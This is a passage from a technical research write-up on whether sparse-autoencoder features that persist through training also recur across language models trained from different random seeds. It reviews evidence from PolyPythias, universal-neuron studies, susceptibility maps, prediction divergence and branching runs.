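|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | Five, from 14M to 410M | 10 | 154 |
| Stanford GPT-2 | 124M and 355M | 5 | about 600 |
| MultiBERTs | One | 25 | 28, for five of the seeds |

PolyPythias is the most convenient set of models for this comparison because they share their architecture and checkpoint schedule with the Pythia models used in most tracking studies. Each new seed changes both the initial weights and the composition of the batches. The training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so the sequences themselves also differ between runs. A difference between two runs could therefore come from the initial weights or from the data order.

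Two of the ten 410M runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in their loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A feature may be missing from these models only because their training went badly, so it makes sense to report results with and without these two runs. The MultiBERTs have no checkpoints between steps 0 and 20,000, when early features would form.

### Measuring persistence and recurrence

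A direct test would score the same features for persistence within one model and recurrence in others:

1. Run every chosen checkpoint of every model on the same tokens and keep the activations from one layer.
2. Train several dictionaries at each checkpoint, each from an independent random start.
3. Take one dictionary for the final checkpoint of one model. For each feature $i$, compute the persistence $P_i$, which is the share of that model's earlier checkpoints with a match.
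4. Compute the recurrence $R_i$, which is the share of the other models with a match at their final checkpoint.
5. Compute the recovery rate $q_i$, which is the share of other dictionaries for the first model's final checkpoint that contain a match.
6. Correlate $P_i$ with $R_i$ over all features, then repeat this with $q_i$ held constant, and again with firing frequency held constant as well.

Features in two independently trained models have to be matched by their firing patterns. Independent initialisations give the models unrelated directions, so the cosine between decoder vectors would usually be close to zero even for a feature they share.

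The recovery rate matters because dictionary noise affects both scores. If a feature is an arbitrary product of one dictionary's training, it will probably have no match at earlier checkpoints or in other models. Many such features would create a positive correlation between the two scores even if every real feature persisted and recurred. The reappearance rates that Gerasimov and colleagues computed for GPT-2 features are an example of $q_i$.

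Starting from the final checkpoint also leaves out features that disappeared during training. A second version of the test could start from a dictionary for step 1,000 and check whether the features that survive are more common in other models at step 1,000 than those that disappear.

### How firing frequency could produce the correlation

Broad or frequent firing could make features both last and recur, even if persistence itself has no bearing on recurrence. In this invented example, half the features are broad and half are narrow, and lasting and recurring are independent within each group.

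| Features | Persist | Recur | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Narrow | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| All | 55% | 45% | 37% |

Over all features, 67 percent of those that persist also recur, compared with 18 percent of those that do not persist. The correlation is 0.49, although it is zero within each group. The partial correlation removes the part due to a third variable $F$, which here is breadth:

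$$r_{PR \cdot F} = \frac{r_{PR} - r_{PF}\, r_{RF}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{PF}^2)(1 - r_{RF}^2)}}$$

Breadth has a correlation of 0.70 with each outcome, so the numerator is $0.49 - 0.70 \times 0.70$, or about zero. Controlling for breadth removes the correlation only if breadth is measured accurately. If the researcher's measure has a correlation of 0.8 with true breadth and its errors are random, the partial correlation is still 0.26, which could easily be mistaken for a real effect.

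This concern is realistic. Stecher and colleagues found that broad features are far more likely to persist. In Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionaries, stable features fire on 0.44 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.18 percent for unstable ones.

If the data lead every model to learn broad features because these help on many tokens, frequency is part of the cause of recurrence, and holding it constant would remove the effect that the hypothesis predicts. The correlation with only $q_i$ held constant tests whether lasting features recur. Holding frequency constant as well tests whether tracking a feature through training predicts recurrence better than counting how often it fires in the finished model.

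### The replication of the persistent carriers

No study appears to have measured this correlation for dictionary features. The closest in subject is by Stecher and colleagues, who found that the number of carriers varied by at most 12 percent across "independent initialisations". Features that were broad when they first appeared made up at least 70 percent of the carriers for every seed.

Stecher and colleagues do not specify whether their replication used new seeds for the language model or only for the dictionary. Dictionary seeds are more likely, because the study cites only the original Pythia suite, which has one run per size, and describes the replication alongside a control with a larger dictionary training budget. Model seeds remain possible, because PolyPythias includes runs of both Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M with different seeds. If only the dictionary seeds changed, the replication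 is not evidence about whether features recur in independently trained models.

Models trained from different seeds could have different carriers. If two models had the same 2,408 live features and each kept 51 of them at random, the two sets would share only about one feature. Testing recurrence would require matching the carriers across models, which Stecher and colleagues do not report doing.

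*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) shows that aggregate statistics can be stable even when individual features are not. Only 1 to 4 percent of features matched between dictionaries trained on the same model from different seeds. But as weights were removed from the model, this rate changed in nearly the same way for every pair of seeds.

Bricken and colleagues found similar dictionary features in different language models, and *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared whole sets of features across models. But neither study links a feature's recurrence to its persistence during training.

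### Neurons in five GPT-2 models

The closest direct evidence is about neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons across five models trained from different random seeds and found that 1 to 5 percent were universal, meaning they consistently fire on the same inputs as a neuron in another model. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked such neurons through training in five GPT-2 Small models from the Stanford suite.

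They correlated the activations of neurons in different models over five million tokens. A neuron counted as universal if its best correlation with a neuron in another model exceeded a random baseline by more than 0.5. The baseline came from randomly mixing the other model's neurons within each layer.

| Checkpoint | Universal at a cut-off of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
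| Step 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| Step 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

More than 80 percent of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint. The rate was above 90 percent in the last two layers and lower in the middle ones. Of the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 Small's feedforward layers, about 1,750 were universal at step 100,000 and 2,050 at step 200,000. If 80 percent of the first group stayed universal, the second group would include 1,400 of them and 650 new ones. Only about 2 percent of the other neurons would then have become universal, so universality tends to last.

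Nandan and colleagues measured how long neurons stay universal, but they did not test the correlation that the hypothesis predicts, because they did not compare how long universal neurons and other neurons keep their firing patterns. Model-specific neurons might be equally stable. The study also did not control for firing frequency, and its first checkpoint comes a quarter of the way through training, which is too late to show which neurons formed early.

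Their data would allow a direct test for neurons. A neuron keeps its position throughout training, so a researcher could correlate its activations at steps 100,000 and 300,000 and compare the result with its best correlation in another model. This would avoid any noise from the dictionaries. But neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and a shared feature may be spread over many neurons, so the fraction of neurons that are universal is a poor estimate of the fraction of features that are.

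Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all universal neurons changes the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the others changes them very little. If so, the predictions barely depend on about 95 percent of the model's feedforward neurons. That is hard to believe, so the ablation needs an independent check before it can support the idea of a shared core.

### Shared development in four small models

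Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, compared development in four models that differed in their initial weights and the order of their training batches. Each has three million parameters and two layers with eight attention heads each. Instead of training dictionaries, Wang and colleagues computed susceptibilities, which measure how each attention head is involved in predicting a token:

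$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(L(w) - L(w^*),\; \ell(w) - L(w)\big)$$

Here $w^*$ is the trained model's weights, $w$ is a version of them with small changes to one head, $L$ is the overall loss and $\ell$ is the loss on the token. A negative value suggests that the head helps to predict the token, and a positive value suggests that it hinders the prediction. Each token has 16 values, one for each head, which Wang and colleagues used to draw a map with similar tokens close together.

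In all four models, the same kinds of token ended up in similar parts of the map. Word endings lay on one side, for example, and tokens that continue a repeated sequence on the other. The values also followed similar curves during training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models share an overall organisation, while the heads that perform each function differ:

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
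|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

The number before the colon is the layer, and the number after it is arbitrary because swapping two heads within a layer does not change what the model computes. Two models have two induction heads and the others have one, which is a better sign of a real difference than different head numbers.

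One shared structure also developed differently across the models. In all four, tokens that follow a run of spaces formed a protrusion that Wang and colleagues call the spacing fin. In seeds 1 and 2, these tokens separated from the rest of the map before forming the fin, but in seeds 3 and 4 they did not.

The maps are compared mainly by eye, and a single axis accounts for 95 percent of the variation in seed 1's values at the end of training. Because the maps show groups of tokens rather than individual features, they are evidence that the models develop similarly in general, but they cannot show whether the longest-lasting features are the ones that recur.

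### When the models' predictions diverge

Comparing predictions shows more precisely when models with different seeds become alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between five seeds at each PolyPythias size. The predictions hardly changed until about step 16, became much more alike until step 256, then diverged sharply until about step 2,000. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest did not.

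In the convergent period, all the models learn how often each token occurs. They diverge when they begin to use context, and most emergent features start to form during this divergence. A feature that appears by step 1,000 could therefore belong to either period, and Stecher and colleagues' early checkpoints are too far apart to determine which.

Predictions for frequent tokens and function words stayed relatively similar across seeds, while predictions for rare tokens ended up further apart than at initialisation. This result is about the frequency of predicted tokens, not of features, but features tied to common words could recur more often for the same reason.

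Agreement between models can also be misleading. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, van der Wal and colleagues found that agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They suspect the peak occurred because the models all chose the same wrong answers at first.

### Branching runs from a common checkpoint

To find out when in training an outcome becomes fixed, researchers can copy a checkpoint and continue training the copies with different random choices, such as the order of the data. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle et al., 2019) used this method to test whether two copies end up in the same region of weight space. The paper measured the error of 30 evenly spaced mixtures of the copies' final weights, $(1-\alpha)W_1 + \alpha W_2$. The error barrier is the highest error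 along this line minus the average error of the two ends. If the copies have errors of 10 and 12 percent and the worst mixture has an error of 45 percent, the barrier is 34 percentage points.

A barrier near zero means the copies are linearly connected. *Model Merging* (2026) summarises results showing that copies of standard vision models are linearly connected if they branch after an early point in training. Copies that branch before that point can end in separate regions, which fits the finding of *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) that training is highly sensitive to initial conditions.

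Two models can have the same features even when the barrier between them is high. If one model is a copy of the other with its neurons in a different order, both compute the same function, but averaging their weights mixes unrelated neurons and can produce a model that performs badly.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared predictions instead of weights. They measured disagreement as the average loss of several models minus the loss of their combined prediction. If two models each have a loss of 2.0 and their combination has a loss of 1.9, the disagreement is 0.1. In small character-level models, disagreement fell as a power law as the models shared more of their training before branching. This smooth decline suggests that training narrows the range of outcomes gradually rather than fixing them at a single step.

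They also found that disagreement between models falls slowly with size. In the public model families they fitted, it fell by roughly 25 to 35 percent with each tenfold increase in size. If features follow the same trend, tests on small models would underestimate recurrence in larger ones.

Branching could distinguish between the explanations that PolyPythias cannot, because it can vary the data order while keeping the initial weights the same. The table uses invented percentages to show what share of lasting features two models would have in common under each explanation.

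| Where the two runs separate | Initial weights decide | Early batches decide | Data and architecture decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different initial weights and batches | 20% | 20% | 70% |
| Step 0, with the same weights | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| Step 1,000, with the same weights | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Short-lived features need the same comparison. If 70 percent of them also recurred in models with different initial weights and batches, the data and architecture would make every model learn many of the same features, but a feature's persistence would not help identify which ones.
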